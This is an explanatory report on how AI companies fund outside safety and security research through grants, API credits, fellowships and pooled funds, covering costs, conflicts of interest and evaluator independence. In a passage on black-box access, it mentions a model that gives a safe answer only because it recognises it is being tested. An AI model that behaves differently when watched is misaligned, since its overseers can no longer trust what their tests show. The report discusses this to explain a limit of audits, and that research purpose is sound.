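# Small grants and API credits for AI safety and security research: how companies fund outside work and what it has produced

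## What the programmes are and who runs them

Companies that build large AI models fund some outside research on the safety and security of those models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, Microsoft and Amazon also contribute. Safety research is about whether an AI system behaves as people intend and what harm it does when it doesn't. Alignment, one branch of it, is about getting a system to follow human intentions in the first place. Security research covers how criminals might use a model to break into computers, how defenders might use the same model to stop them, and how to protect the model itself. The support goes to university groups, nonprofits, think tanks and individuals, in amounts from about a thousand dollars to about two million.

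### Grants, credits, fellowships and pooled funds

A grant is support for an agreed project that the recipient does not pay back. Recipients can spend a cash grant, or direct funding, on salaries, equipment or any supplier within the project. Companies also use the word "grant" for gifts of their own product, such as API credits. An API (application programming interface) lets a program, rather than a person in a chat window, send requests to a company's model, and the company charges by use. Someone who wants to put ten thousand test questions to a model and score the answers automatically needs the API. API credits are a free allowance for that use. They usually have an expiry date and cannot be exchanged for cash.

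A fellowship supports a person for a fixed period, typically with a stipend, computing and a mentor from the company. The Safety Fellowship that OpenAI (2026) announced in April offers this kind of support from September 2026 to February 2027, and fellows get API credits but no access to internal systems. Anthropic designed its own Fellows Program for a first group of 10 to 15 people, working full-time for six months. But "fellowship" can also mean temporary employment on a company's product, which is a different category from support for outside research. Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* describes four-month contracts, at $100,000 to $167,000, for scholars who build datasets and tests for Claude. According to Anthropic, the work of a pilot group already informs the model's training.

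In a pooled fund, several companies, charities or governments contribute, and grants are awarded through a single process. Pooling can give researchers some independence from the companies whose systems they study, especially when an administrator separate from the funders runs the call for proposals and holds the grant agreements.

A grant funds research on a question that nobody has answered yet. It differs from a bug bounty, which pays for a particular flaw after someone has found it, and from a paid testing contract, which buys a service that the company has specified.

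### From 2023 to the autumn of 2026

OpenAI started the first of these programmes in June 2023, setting aside $1 million for projects that use AI to defend computer systems. The grants came in increments of $10,000, payable in credits, cash or equivalents. The programme's stated aims included boosting AI-powered cybersecurity and measuring it, so it had both a public and a commercial purpose from the start.

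A pooled fund followed four months later. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* puts the fund at over $10 million and lists its backers as the Forum's founding members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with the Packard and McGovern foundations, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, ran the fund at first. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum, which is the companies' own association, took over the management, leaving the fund without an independent administrator.

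In December 2023, OpenAI launched *Superalignment Fast Grants*, the largest programme it has run under its own name in this field. The $10 million programme, a partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, offered $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers to work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Graduate students could apply for $150,000 over a year, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants didn't need experience in alignment work.

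Companies provide API credits through separate programmes. According to Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, the company began letting selected researchers use Claude in 2022, before the model was on sale. Alignment researchers once applied by emailing a few sentences about their plans. Anthropic substantially revised the scheme in July 2024. According to its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), it now receives thousands of applications, reviews them monthly and normally awards $1,000 in credits. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 through a similar standing programme, which it reopened in February 2025 for researchers "using our products" to study responsible deployment and the risks of AI.

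The biggest pooled effort is the Alignment Project, which the UK government announced on 30 July 2025 in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, with over £15 million behind it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, promised up to £5 million in cloud-computing credits. Anthropic also contributed computing, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* put the new total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The institute, a government body, runs the selection with expert reviewers and a moderation board. Companies have some presence in the project's governance, since the advisory board includes Zico Kolter, whom Transformer identifies as a member of OpenAI's board, and a researcher at Google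 DeepMind.

From late 2025 the calls moved towards the effects of AI on its users and on society. In December, OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered up to $2 million and drew more than 1,000 applications. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* promised grants and credits for work that builds on the company's policy proposals and related ideas. In August, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) named 14 winners, who share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits. Most of them study taxes, benefits, energy or public services. Three are closer to safety and security. The Institute for Security and Technology will work on warning signs of AI systems that improve themselves without control, the Nuclear Threat Initiative on sharing information about biological risks across borders, and the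 Council on Strategic Risks on training national-security officials in AI safety.

Two other companies also announced programmes in August 2026. Anthropic offered funding, model access and technical help to researchers who build open-source tests of how models affect their users' wellbeing. Research Live's *Anthropic to fund research on AI and wellbeing* puts the programme at $5 million. Thinking Machines Lab, a smaller developer, offered only credits. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) promises up to $50,000 for use on Tinker, the company's service for retraining models. On 8 September, OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) committed $5 million to research on users aged 13 to 17, in grants of up to $1 million, with decisions due by 13 November.

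| Programme | Funder | Date | Stated size | Cash or credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Grant Program | OpenAI | June 2023 | $1M | Either |
| AI Safety Fund | Companies and charities, through the Frontier Model Forum | October 2023 | Over $10M | Cash |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | OpenAI with Eric Schmidt | December 2023 | $10M | Cash; part of student awards for computing |
| External Researcher Access Program | Anthropic | Revised July 2024 | $1,000 per award as a rule | Credits |
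| Researcher Access Program | OpenAI | Reopened February 2025 | Up to $1,000 per award | Credits |
| Alignment Project | Governments, charities and companies, through the UK AI Security Institute | July 2025 | Over £15M, later £27M | Both |
| Mental health grants | OpenAI | December 2025 | Up to $2M | Cash |
| Safety Fellowship | OpenAI | April 2026 | No total stated | Stipend, computing and credits |
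| Policy grants | OpenAI | Awards in August 2026 | $1M plus up to $1M in credits | Both |
| Wellbeing grants | Anthropic | August 2026 | $5M | Cash and model access |
| Safety Research Grants | Thinking Machines Lab | August 2026 | Up to $50,000 per award | Credits |
| Teen development grants | OpenAI | September 2026 | $5M | Cash |

After the call on teenagers, the new money went mostly to other subjects. In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each committed $5 million to a $15 million initiative to help mathematicians cope with AI. The Simons Foundation will manage and award the money (NDTV, *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians*). On 28 October Anthropic extended free Claude credits to 20 scientific partners (*AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions*, 2026). OpenAI also plans to place "embedded assessors" from four outside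 organisations inside the company (Head Topics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, November). That plan concerns safety, but it gives evaluators access rather than a research grant.

No new safety grant programme from Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta has come to light since September 2026. Google, Microsoft and Amazon contribute mainly through the two pooled funds. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* reports that Google runs student and fellowship schemes, only some of them on safety, and that Microsoft and Meta support outside work through academic partnerships and residencies. Because these schemes mix safety with general AI research, it is hard to tell how much any of these companies spends on safety.

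### How large the sums are

OpenAI has the most programmes, and its pledges for cybersecurity, alignment, the Alignment Project, mental health, policy and teenagers add up to about $27.5 million over a little more than three years. That total is generous because it counts every maximum as paid in full, values credits at face value and includes Schmidt's share of the 2023 programme. It leaves out the standing credit programme, the fellowship and OpenAI's part of the AI Safety Fund, which have no separate totals.

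OpenAI's chief financial officer said its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News (*OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026). That is about $55 million a day, so three years of pledges equal roughly half a day's revenue, or 0.14% of one year's.

Revenue is a crude yardstick because it has to cover the cost of running the models, and the comparison leaves out what the companies spend on safety research by their own staff. It also leaves out the OpenAI Foundation, which gives separately and has committed $25 billion to health research and what it calls AI resilience without saying how fast it will pay the money out, according to The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits*. The companies have been much more generous elsewhere. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing the effects of AI on jobs,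 forty times the size of its wellbeing programme. OpenAI promised 100,000 academics free use of its most advanced models through 2027, as Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reported, and each may invite four colleagues.

### Why companies pay, and why people distrust the money

OpenAI makes the fullest case for funding outside researchers in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which accompanied its $7.5 million contribution to the Alignment Project. It gives two reasons. First, it concedes that large labs have an advantage only in research that needs the newest models and a great deal of computing, and may have none in theoretical work, economics or cryptography. Second, if today's dominant alignment methods stop working as models improve, the field will need people who were already trying something different, and a company's own staff tend to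 work on the company's roadmap. OpenAI also says that its money does not influence how the project selects grantees.

Companies also fund outside research for reasons closer to their own needs. Anthropic says it has found that supporting people new to safety research speeds up progress on its own safety priorities. OpenAI wanted its mental health grants to produce datasets, tests and insights that could inform both its own safety work and the wider field. A test that helps OpenAI notice a user in distress may also help its competitors do so, if the researcher publishes it.

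A company that funds this research has a conflict of interest because it sells the product being studied. It gains if the research makes the product safer, but it also gains if researchers build their methods around the product, if its name appears beside respected ones, or if awkward questions go to people with too little money to answer them. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) openly lists safety research and discounts for scientific institutions among activities that have both public benefit and "for-profit value", and gives this combination as the reason for keeping them inside the company.

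*Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms* (Matias and Epps, 2025) criticises company grants of this kind. It uses "grantwashing" to mean giving a token sum to research that cannot succeed because the company holds back the necessary data and resources. The paper notes that OpenAI announced its mental health grants a week after its lawyers had denied responsibility for a teenager's suicide. The grants ran from $5,000 to $100,000, while the median research project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health in 2024 was $642,918. The paper also says that Meta gave $50,000 grants to six scientists studying Instagram and wellbeing in 2019, while, according to a recent court ruling, its leaders pressed internal researchers to change their work to limit the company's liability. Matias and Epps report that in their own projects, bereaved families have refused to speak to scientists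 who take money from the companies the families blame. They want AI companies to give 3 to 5% of their annual research budgets to independent safety science instead, on the model of the Human Genome Project's spending on ethics.

Matias and Epps's argument is strongest where an answer depends on patients, long observation or the company's own records of how people use its product. Their claim that underfunded studies inevitably end inconclusively is weaker as a general rule, because a small grant can pay for a useful dataset or a test of a model's answers, neither of which needs a clinical trial. The size of a grant also does not show what the funder intended or what the recipient found. OpenAI's later call for proposals on teenagers, with grants of up to $1 million, addresses the complaint about size, although the company may favour proposals that involve ChatGPT.

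### What a judge of such a programme has to ask

A company that funds outside research must first decide whether to give money, API credits, or access to models that the public cannot use. It must then decide which projects deserve support and who should choose them. Recipients have to ask which terms would let them publish an unwelcome result and keep their accounts while they test the company's product for faults. The remaining questions are what papers, tools and datasets the safety grants have produced, what the security grants have produced, and whether anyone uses the results.

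A good researcher might have done the same work without a grant, so a long list of outputs does not settle what the money achieved. Evaluators have to estimate the grant's additionality, which is the part of the work that would not have happened without it. They also need to know whether the money biased the research. Studies that an interested party pays for may tend to reach conclusions in its favour, which is known as a funding effect. A company can also get favourable results without pressuring anyone, by funding honest researchers whose methods already tend to produce them. This is called industrial selection, and reading each paper for signs of interference will not reveal it. Evaluators need both answers to say whether a programme has yielded useful public work, promoted the funder's products, or done both.

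## Choosing between money, credits and model access

The right form of support depends on what a study lacks. One group may have money for salaries but none for querying a model, while another has plenty of free model use but nobody to read the answers. Cash helps both, because it can pay for wages or for model use at the list price, while credits cannot pay wages. However, cash cannot buy access to models and features that companies keep off the market and open only to outsiders they select, which the table below calls special access. The table also mentions open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model so that anyone can run it and examine its internals.

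| What the researcher wants to do | Cash | API credits | Cloud-computing credits | Special access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay staff or annotators | Yes | No | No | No |
| Question the funder's public models | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Usually |
| Question rival companies' models | Yes | No | Sometimes | No |
| Look inside an open-weight model | Yes, on rented computers | No | Yes | Not needed |
| Look inside a company's private model | No | No | No | Only if the agreement allows it |
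| Test a model before its release | No | No | No | Only if the agreement allows it |

### How the two standing credit programmes work

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program is open to people at universities, other research organisations and research nonprofits, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. Applicants must live in a country where the company offers its API. They can propose a project on one of OpenAI's suggested topics, which include alignment, misuse, fairness and effects on society, or on a topic of their own. OpenAI is especially interested in researchers who have little money or institutional backing.

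OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December. Reviewers check whether the proposal fits the programme's priorities and whether the applicant and institution are genuine. Successful applicants wait four to six weeks for up to $1,000 in credits, so someone who applies in early April may not start until late July or August. The credits work on any of OpenAI's public models and expire after 12 months. OpenAI does not extend them, add to an existing award, or move them to a new university when a researcher changes jobs. A researcher who needs more credits has to apply again and can describe their progress in the new application.

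Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program is quicker and narrower. Applicants fill in a form about their team and topic, and Anthropic reviews applications on the first Monday of each month. The program supports only safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority. It usually awards $1,000 in credits, and more in rare cases. A research group can apply once and share the credits among its members. The credits cover the standard Claude models through the API, but not the Claude chat application or unreleased models. Anthropic's usage policy applies.

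Anthropic can receive thousands of applications in a single week, so it does not reply to unsuccessful applicants or give reasons. A researcher who hears nothing after the monthly review has to assume the application was rejected. Not replying keeps the programme cheap to run, but applicants do not learn whether they were rejected because of their topic, their method or bad luck.

### What $1,000 buys

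Companies charge for API use by the token. Tokens are the small units of text, code or images that a model reads and writes, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains. Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates an average web page at about 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF form at about 125,000. Input tokens, which the model reads, cost less than output tokens, which it writes.

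Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reported these prices at the model's September launch, and Anthropic still listed them in November.

Suppose a researcher sends the model 5,000 test questions of 2,000 tokens each and gets back answers of 1,000 tokens each. The questions total 10 million tokens and cost $40, and the answers total 5 million tokens and cost $100. The test costs $140, so a $1,000 award would pay for it seven times.

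Agents use up the money much faster. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser, and at each step it usually has to reread everything so far. A run that takes in 1 million tokens and writes 50,000 costs $4 for input and $1 for output, or $5 in total. The award covers 200 such runs, which is enough to try ten tasks twenty times each, but not to cover a wide range of tasks and repeat each one often enough to measure a rare failure.

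Researchers can make the award last longer by batching requests and caching input. Anthropic charges half price for batched requests, which must be able to wait, and this cuts the cost of the 5,000 questions to $70. With caching, the system stores recent material, and Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens when the model rereads it. If 900,000 of the agent's million input tokens are reread and the other 100,000 are new material stored at $5 per million, the run costs about $1.68 instead of $5, and the award covers nearly 600 runs.

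The choice of model matters even more. The same 5,000 questions cost $3.50 on Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, and $280 on Claude Fable 5.2, which costs twice as much as Opus 5.5. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40 per million tokens, the same as Fable 5.2. At that price, a $1,000 OpenAI credit buys 100 of the agent runs above, before any discount.

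These sums are enough for a pilot or a single well-defined test, but too small for checking whether a result is stable. Asking each of the 5,000 questions in three wordings, with five answers to each wording, multiplies the $140 cost by fifteen, to $2,100, or $1,050 with the batch discount. Scoring the 75,000 answers, by people or by machine, costs extra.

### What a credit costs the company

A company that gives away $1,000 of credits usually spends less than $1,000. Let F be the face value of the credits that recipients use. Let c be the cost of serving that use, as a share of the list price, and let s be the share of it that recipients would have bought with their own money. For the share s, the company does the same work as before but no longer gets paid for it, so it loses the full price. For the rest it loses only the cost of serving. If the company has spare computing capacity, the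 total is:

cost = sF + c(1 − s)F = F(c + s(1 − c))

If c is 0.4 and s is 0.25, the cost is F × (0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6), or 0.55F, so a $1,000 award costs the company $550. Both values are illustrative assumptions, and s is especially uncertain because it depends on what recipients would have done without the award.

Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale now provides some evidence on c. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.29 billion, which puts c at about 0.15. With s still at 0.25, a $1,000 award would cost about $360. This value of c is an average over everything Anthropic sells, including subscriptions and discounted contracts, so the true value for research accounts could be higher or lower.

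It also leaves out the cost of developing the models. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* says that models less than about six months old brought in over 80% of third-quarter revenue, which suggests that Anthropic has to keep developing new models to maintain its income. If half of research and development counts as a cost of serving customers, a proportion that OnlyCFO calls arbitrary, c rises to about 0.45 and the award costs about $580. The lower figure, which excludes development, is the better guide to the cost of one more award, since a few thousand free accounts don't require Anthropic to train another model.

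The formula's weakest assumption is that the company has spare capacity. Anthropic says in the filing, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, that it has worked in a "compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". If every free request displaces a paying customer's request, the company loses the full $1,000 regardless of c and s. The true cost is probably between the formula's result and $1,000, because demand varies over the day and batch requests can wait until it falls.

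Credits that expire unused cost the company almost nothing. Readers therefore can't tell much about what a company will spend from a headline such as "up to $1 million in credits" until it reports how much recipients used.

The company may also recover part of the cost later, because researchers who write their software around its API have a reason to keep buying from it when the credits run out. Companies use credits as an ordinary sales tool, too. In October, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) announced a monthly API credit for paying subscribers, to help them build applications on the company's platform. The research programme has a different purpose, but both schemes give people practice with the same product.

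### What credits cannot buy

The most obvious gap is labour. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied twelve projects that evaluated AI for African languages, users or institutions. In some, people or expertise were scarcer than computing. The South African team behind SAfriSenti, a collection of more than 115,000 tweets in five languages, relied on volunteers to label the tweets, and the supply of volunteers limited the collection's size. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, needed only about 20 hours on high-end processors for its study of speech recognition. A study of fetal ultrasound scans led from Barcelona used a single ordinary graphics card. The African hospitals that supplied the scans took no part in the analysis, which Adan and colleagues attribute to a lack of expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the evaluation rather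 than a lack of hardware.

A company's API credits also don't pay for tests of its rivals' models. Running the 5,000 questions would cost $140 on Claude Opus 5.5 and, at the prices TecAdmin lists, $280 on GPT-6.2 Astra and $105 on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Anthropic's credits would cover only the first $140 of that $525. Without results from the other two models, the researcher could not tell whether a fault is specific to Claude or common to large models. Teams deal with this by combining sources of support. IrokoBench, a set of tests in 17 African languages, used five short-term sources, including OpenAI's programme, a Google academic programme and computing credits from Oracle. Each source added its own terms and end date.

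An API also gives researchers only black-box access, which means they see the text that goes into the model and the text that comes out. They can't see its weights (the numbers fixed by training) or its activations (the numbers that change as it processes a request). This matters because two models may give the same safe answer for different reasons. One would refuse in any circumstances, while the other has recognised that it is being tested. Researchers who can read the activations may be able to tell the two apart, but those with only the answers have to vary the test and hope that the difference shows.

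Adan and colleagues draw here on *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and others. They sensibly add that how much black-box access harms an evaluation depends on what the evaluation sets out to measure. In a joint exercise, government AI institutes found just by reading models' answers that the models gave partial harmful instructions in Kiswahili despite adding disclaimers. But OpenAI's suggested topics for its credits include how models work mechanistically and what hidden knowledge they hold, and API access is poorly suited to studying either.

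API credits also may not cover fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little more on chosen examples. Safety researchers use it to test, for instance, how easily someone could train away a model's safeguards. Anthropic's credit programme does not cover fine-tuning, which the company offers only as a preview through Amazon's cloud. The description of OpenAI's programme does not mention it, so applicants who need it should ask first. Thinking Machines Lab's credits, by contrast, are for a fine-tuning service.

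Some models are closed to ordinary customers at any price. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, at the same price as Fable 5.2 but mainly to organisations that pass its verification programmes. A security researcher who needs a model that will answer questions about attacks may gain more from verification than from $50,000 in credits. Anthropic also reserves unreleased models for "a very limited number" of testing partnerships. Adan and colleagues found no documented access to unreleased models in any of their twelve projects, so their evidence came too late to affect release decisions.

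Finally, credits do not guarantee that anyone can repeat the test. Companies retire old models, and once a model has gone from the API, nobody outside the company can rerun a test on it to check the result. TecAdmin reports that Anthropic promises to keep Claude Fable 5.2 available until at least 9 November 2027, a year after its release. That may be too short for a study that takes six months to run and then waits for peer reviewers, who may ask for another test. Anthropic accepts requests for access to some retired models, but it handles them outside the credit programme and charges the standard price. If researchers save every prompt, setting and answer, other people can check the scoring after the model is gone, although they cannot get new answers from it. Researchers can keep running tests on an open-weight model as long as someone keeps a copy.

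### Who controls the equipment

Even when credits buy what a study needs, the provider can end them. Adan and colleagues built a framework to describe that dependence, with four dimensions:

- **Power** covers who designs the evaluation and who controls the computing, data, money and model access that it runs on.
- **Access** covers the terms on which the evaluators get those resources, such as who is eligible, how long the resources last and whether the provider renews them.
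- **Adequacy** covers whether the resources and methods are good enough for the purpose, and whether the test fits the place where people will use the system.
- **Independence** covers whether evaluators can choose what to test, run and repeat the test, publish the results and carry on without needing anyone's approval.

Adan and colleagues treat cash and credits differently on the dimension of power. They count evaluators as controlling their resources if the evaluators hold them for the whole funded period and the provider cannot withdraw them at its discretion. A charitable grant meets both conditions, but credits from a provider do not, so the coding rule gives credit recipients only partial control.

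To apply the framework, the researchers searched for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They examined 47 candidates in detail and kept twelve. Three researchers coded each project separately from public documents, then settled their differences by discussion. They found that teams that controlled an evaluation's design but not its resources never had more than partial independence. Only two projects reached a high level of independence. Sunbird AI had a grant from the Hewlett Foundation, and SAfriSenti used university computers and cloud services that it paid for.

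The finding is weaker than it sounds. Adan and colleagues define independence partly as the ability to run and repeat tests, so a team that lacks secure resources scores lower almost by definition, as they acknowledge. The relevant comparison also covers only six of the twelve projects, because two ran no models and African participants did not lead the design in four others. Of the six, the four that relied on providers' credits scored "partial" and the other two scored "high".

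The coding is also inconsistent. Under the stated rule, all four credit-funded projects should count as having partial control, but the results list only one that way, the South African company Lelapa AI, and list the other three as having none. Correcting this would not change their independence scores, but the inconsistency shows how much the categories depend on judgement.

According to the study, all four credit-funded teams published independently, so the "partial" score reflects a risk to their work, not a known case of interference. Paying does not remove that risk entirely, since a provider can also suspend a paying customer's account, though cash lets a team move its work elsewhere and, if the budget allows, continue when the free allowance ends. The five benchmarking projects in the study would need more computing to test each new model as it appears, but none had secured any beyond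 its current work.

National wealth does not fully explain the pattern. Adan and colleagues also examined three joint tests by an international network of AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Canada, like Kenya, translated and analysed material but had no documented part in running the models in any of the tests. The public record does not show whether either country wanted to run them.

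### Credits from Google, Microsoft and Amazon

Cloud-computing credits are less restrictive than API credits because researchers can use them to rent computers, install software, run open-weight models and train new ones. Lelapa AI used free Microsoft Azure credits to train and test InkubaLM, a small model for African languages, on eight high-end processors, and kept ownership of the model. The team could also have used those processors to study the internals of any open-weight model that fit on them.

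The terms of cloud credits resemble those of API credits in other ways. According to Adan and colleagues, as of December 2025 Google's research credits expired at the end of each cycle and Amazon's after 12 months, and researchers had to compete again for more. Microsoft's lasted for the length of each agreement. They found no published rules from any of the three companies on what recipients may publish. Their comparison is the best available, but it lists the duration of OpenAI's credits as undisclosed, although OpenAI states it. Applicants should check the current terms, including whether the credits cover the commercial models that these cloud providers resell.

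### When credits are the better choice

For a recipient, $1,000 in cash is almost always at least as good as $1,000 in credits. Credits make sense when the company would give more in credits than in cash. On the assumptions used earlier, a company willing to spend $55,000 could offer either $55,000 in cash or $100,000 in credits. The recipient is better off with the credits if each dollar of credit is worth more than 55 cents to them. A team that has its salaries covered and needs to send $100,000 worth of questions to Claude is better off with the credits. A team that needs $10,000 worth of questions and a research assistant is better off with the cash. If the company has no spare capacity, credits cost it as much as cash, so it can't offer more in credits for the same cost.

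Credits save the company the most when they go to recipients who could use the model well but could not have paid for it. A rich laboratory that would have bought the same use anyway keeps its money, and the company loses the full price. OpenAI's preference for researchers with limited resources therefore makes economic sense as well as being fair. But these researchers are also more likely to lack the staff time to use the credits, which is an argument for adding a small cash stipend.

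Credits also suit short projects that study the funder's own public model and need only its outputs. A doctoral student who wants to know whether Claude gives different medical advice in two languages can find out for a few hundred dollars, and a $1,000 credit award takes little administration for either side. If the pilot finds a difference, a cash grant can pay for translators, tests of rival models and a larger sample.

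Credits are a poor choice for monitoring a model over several years, for comparing companies or for a study whose main expense is people. They are also a poor fit for research that tries to make the funder's model misbehave, because the company may suspend the account for it. In those cases a funder can add credits or special access to a cash grant, as OpenAI did when it gave its policy researchers both cash and credits.

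A company that prefers to give credits can fix some of their faults at little cost. It could keep the credits valid until the recipient's paper has passed peer review, instead of letting them expire after 12 months, and keep the tested version of the model available for the same period. It could also let researchers keep their credits when they move to a new university. Larger awards would help research on agents, where $1,000 buys 200 runs at full price, but if a researcher can repeat those 200 runs, other people can check the results.

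## Deciding what to fund and whom

A company starts to influence outside research when it writes a call for proposals, because it then decides which questions count as relevant, who may apply, how long they have to write and what reviewers will reward. Researchers who need the money adjust their plans to fit the call, and most of those whose questions fall outside it never apply. A full list of rejected proposals would therefore not show what research the call had discouraged.

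A company can influence what researchers study without interfering in their results, as OpenAI's cybersecurity grants show. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) lists five priorities for new applications, the first of which is using AI to detect and patch faults in software. In the same post, OpenAI says it intends its own models to lead the industry at that task. Better patching helps everyone who uses software, so the overlap is no reason to reject the research. But if a researcher has two good ideas, one about patching and one about something OpenAI has no plans for, they have a reason to propose the one about patching.

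### Four OpenAI calls compared

OpenAI's calls on alignment, mental health, policy and teenagers differ widely in how much the company told applicants about what it wanted.

| Call | Topics | Who could apply | What reviewers look for | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, December 2023 | Named technical directions, others welcome | Academic labs, nonprofits, individuals, graduate students; no alignment experience needed | No formal criteria in the launch post | Not named in the launch post |
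| Mental health, December 2025 | Nine examples, others welcome | Adults with a research affiliation or significant mental health experience; for-profits a low priority | Deliverables or insights useful to OpenAI's safety work and the field | Internal researchers and experts |
| Policy, awards in August 2026 | Ideas that test, challenge or build on OpenAI's policy paper | People and organisations; no detailed rules in the award announcement | No formal criteria in the award announcement | Not named in the award announcement |
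| Teen development, September 2026 | Four priorities | Adults with a research affiliation or relevant experience; for-profits a low priority | Ten published criteria | Internal experts and advisers |

OpenAI named three main directions for its alignment grants. Weak-to-strong generalisation is the study of how a powerful model behaves after a weaker supervisor has trained it, because people might one day have to train systems smarter than themselves. Interpretability means working out what happens inside a model, for instance to build a lie detector for it. Scalable oversight uses AI to help people check other AI systems' work on tasks too complex to judge unaided. OpenAI also welcomed other work, including research on honesty and resistance to attack.

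OpenAI based these grants on its view that superintelligence could arrive within ten years and that training methods which rely on human judgement might then fail. Researchers more concerned with the harms of existing chatbots had less to offer. Among those working on superintelligence alignment, almost anyone capable could compete, and OpenAI was looking for newcomers. It promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline and advised applicants to keep the main application short and describe their background, what they would concretely do and why it mattered for alignment.

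The mental health call had a broader subject but a more practical purpose. OpenAI (2025) suggested nine topics, including how people express distress in different cultures, whether slang gets past existing safeguards, how clinicians use AI, and how a chatbot should speak to teenagers or to someone who is grieving. Research on most of these topics would improve the product's answers. None of them is about whether months of talking to a chatbot leave people better or worse off.

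Applicants could still have proposed such a study, because OpenAI said its list of topics was not complete. But they had 18 days to write a proposal and could ask for at most $100,000, which made a long study of patients difficult. Like the topic list, these limits favoured small projects with quick deliverables.

The policy grants started from OpenAI's own paper on industrial policy, and some of the winning projects it announced suit the company's interests. Two will examine a "Right to AI", which could widen access to the kind of product OpenAI sells, and the Abundance Institute will compare how US states can expand electricity supply to meet demand from data centres. The Tax Foundation's study may be less welcome to OpenAI, since it will assess ways to tax an economy in which AI shifts income from wages to profits.

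*OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that the American winners come from across the political spectrum. That is some protection against partisan bias. It is weaker evidence of whether OpenAI funded its critics, because think tanks on the left and right may hold the same view of the company.

It is unclear how OpenAI chose these 14. The Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026) lists the criteria as the feasibility, cost and responsible implementation of the proposed policies. But OpenAI's announcement lists these as topics the grantees will study, so the newspaper probably misread it. The article, which was produced with help from generative AI, also dates the policy paper to June instead of April.

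### The teen development call

OpenAI gave far more detail in its call for proposals on teenagers. The four priorities were emotional development, social relationships, differences between groups and kinds of use, and the safeguards, designs and policies that might help. OpenAI also asked how patterns of use relate to teenagers' development, which is close to the question missing from the mental health examples. Applicants had four weeks to write a proposal of up to three pages, with a summary, timeline, budget and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Those planning to study minors also had to explain how they would obtain consent, protect privacy and respond when a teenager disclosed harm.

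Any research funder might use eight of OpenAI's ten criteria: rigour, relevance to public debate, quality of the proposal, ethics, feasibility, expertise, attention to diverse populations, and the chance that someone can act on the findings. The other two can conflict. Under "independence and credibility", reviewers consider whether a project can produce trustworthy findings "regardless of whether those findings are favorable to providers of AI products". Under "complementarity", they consider whether it adds to existing evidence and "complements OpenAI's internal research agenda". OpenAI also says it may favour research involving ChatGPT.

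Both provisions have an innocent explanation. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT has a billion users of all ages, so a fault in it matters more than the same fault in a little-used rival. OpenAI can also fix the faults that a study finds in its own product, but not those in other companies' products. The complementarity provision could help outside teams avoid repeating OpenAI's internal research, but the call does not set out the internal agenda, so applicants have to guess what would complement it.

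Reviewers who work for the company could use these provisions to favor studies that would improve ChatGPT over studies that question whether teenagers should have it. *The Experiment Already Running* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, distinguishes research on how teenagers use AI and which design changes help them, which takes the product for granted, from research on whether a chatbot designed to hold people's attention can be safe for a 15-year-old at all. In 2025, Character.AI, a competitor that also faces lawsuits, decided to end open-ended chat for under-18s.

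OpenAI, by contrast, announced a separate version of ChatGPT for teens in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, three weeks before the call opened. It automatically moves users into that version if its system estimates that they are under 18. Findings from the grants can still change the teen version, but they will arrive after OpenAI has decided to offer it.

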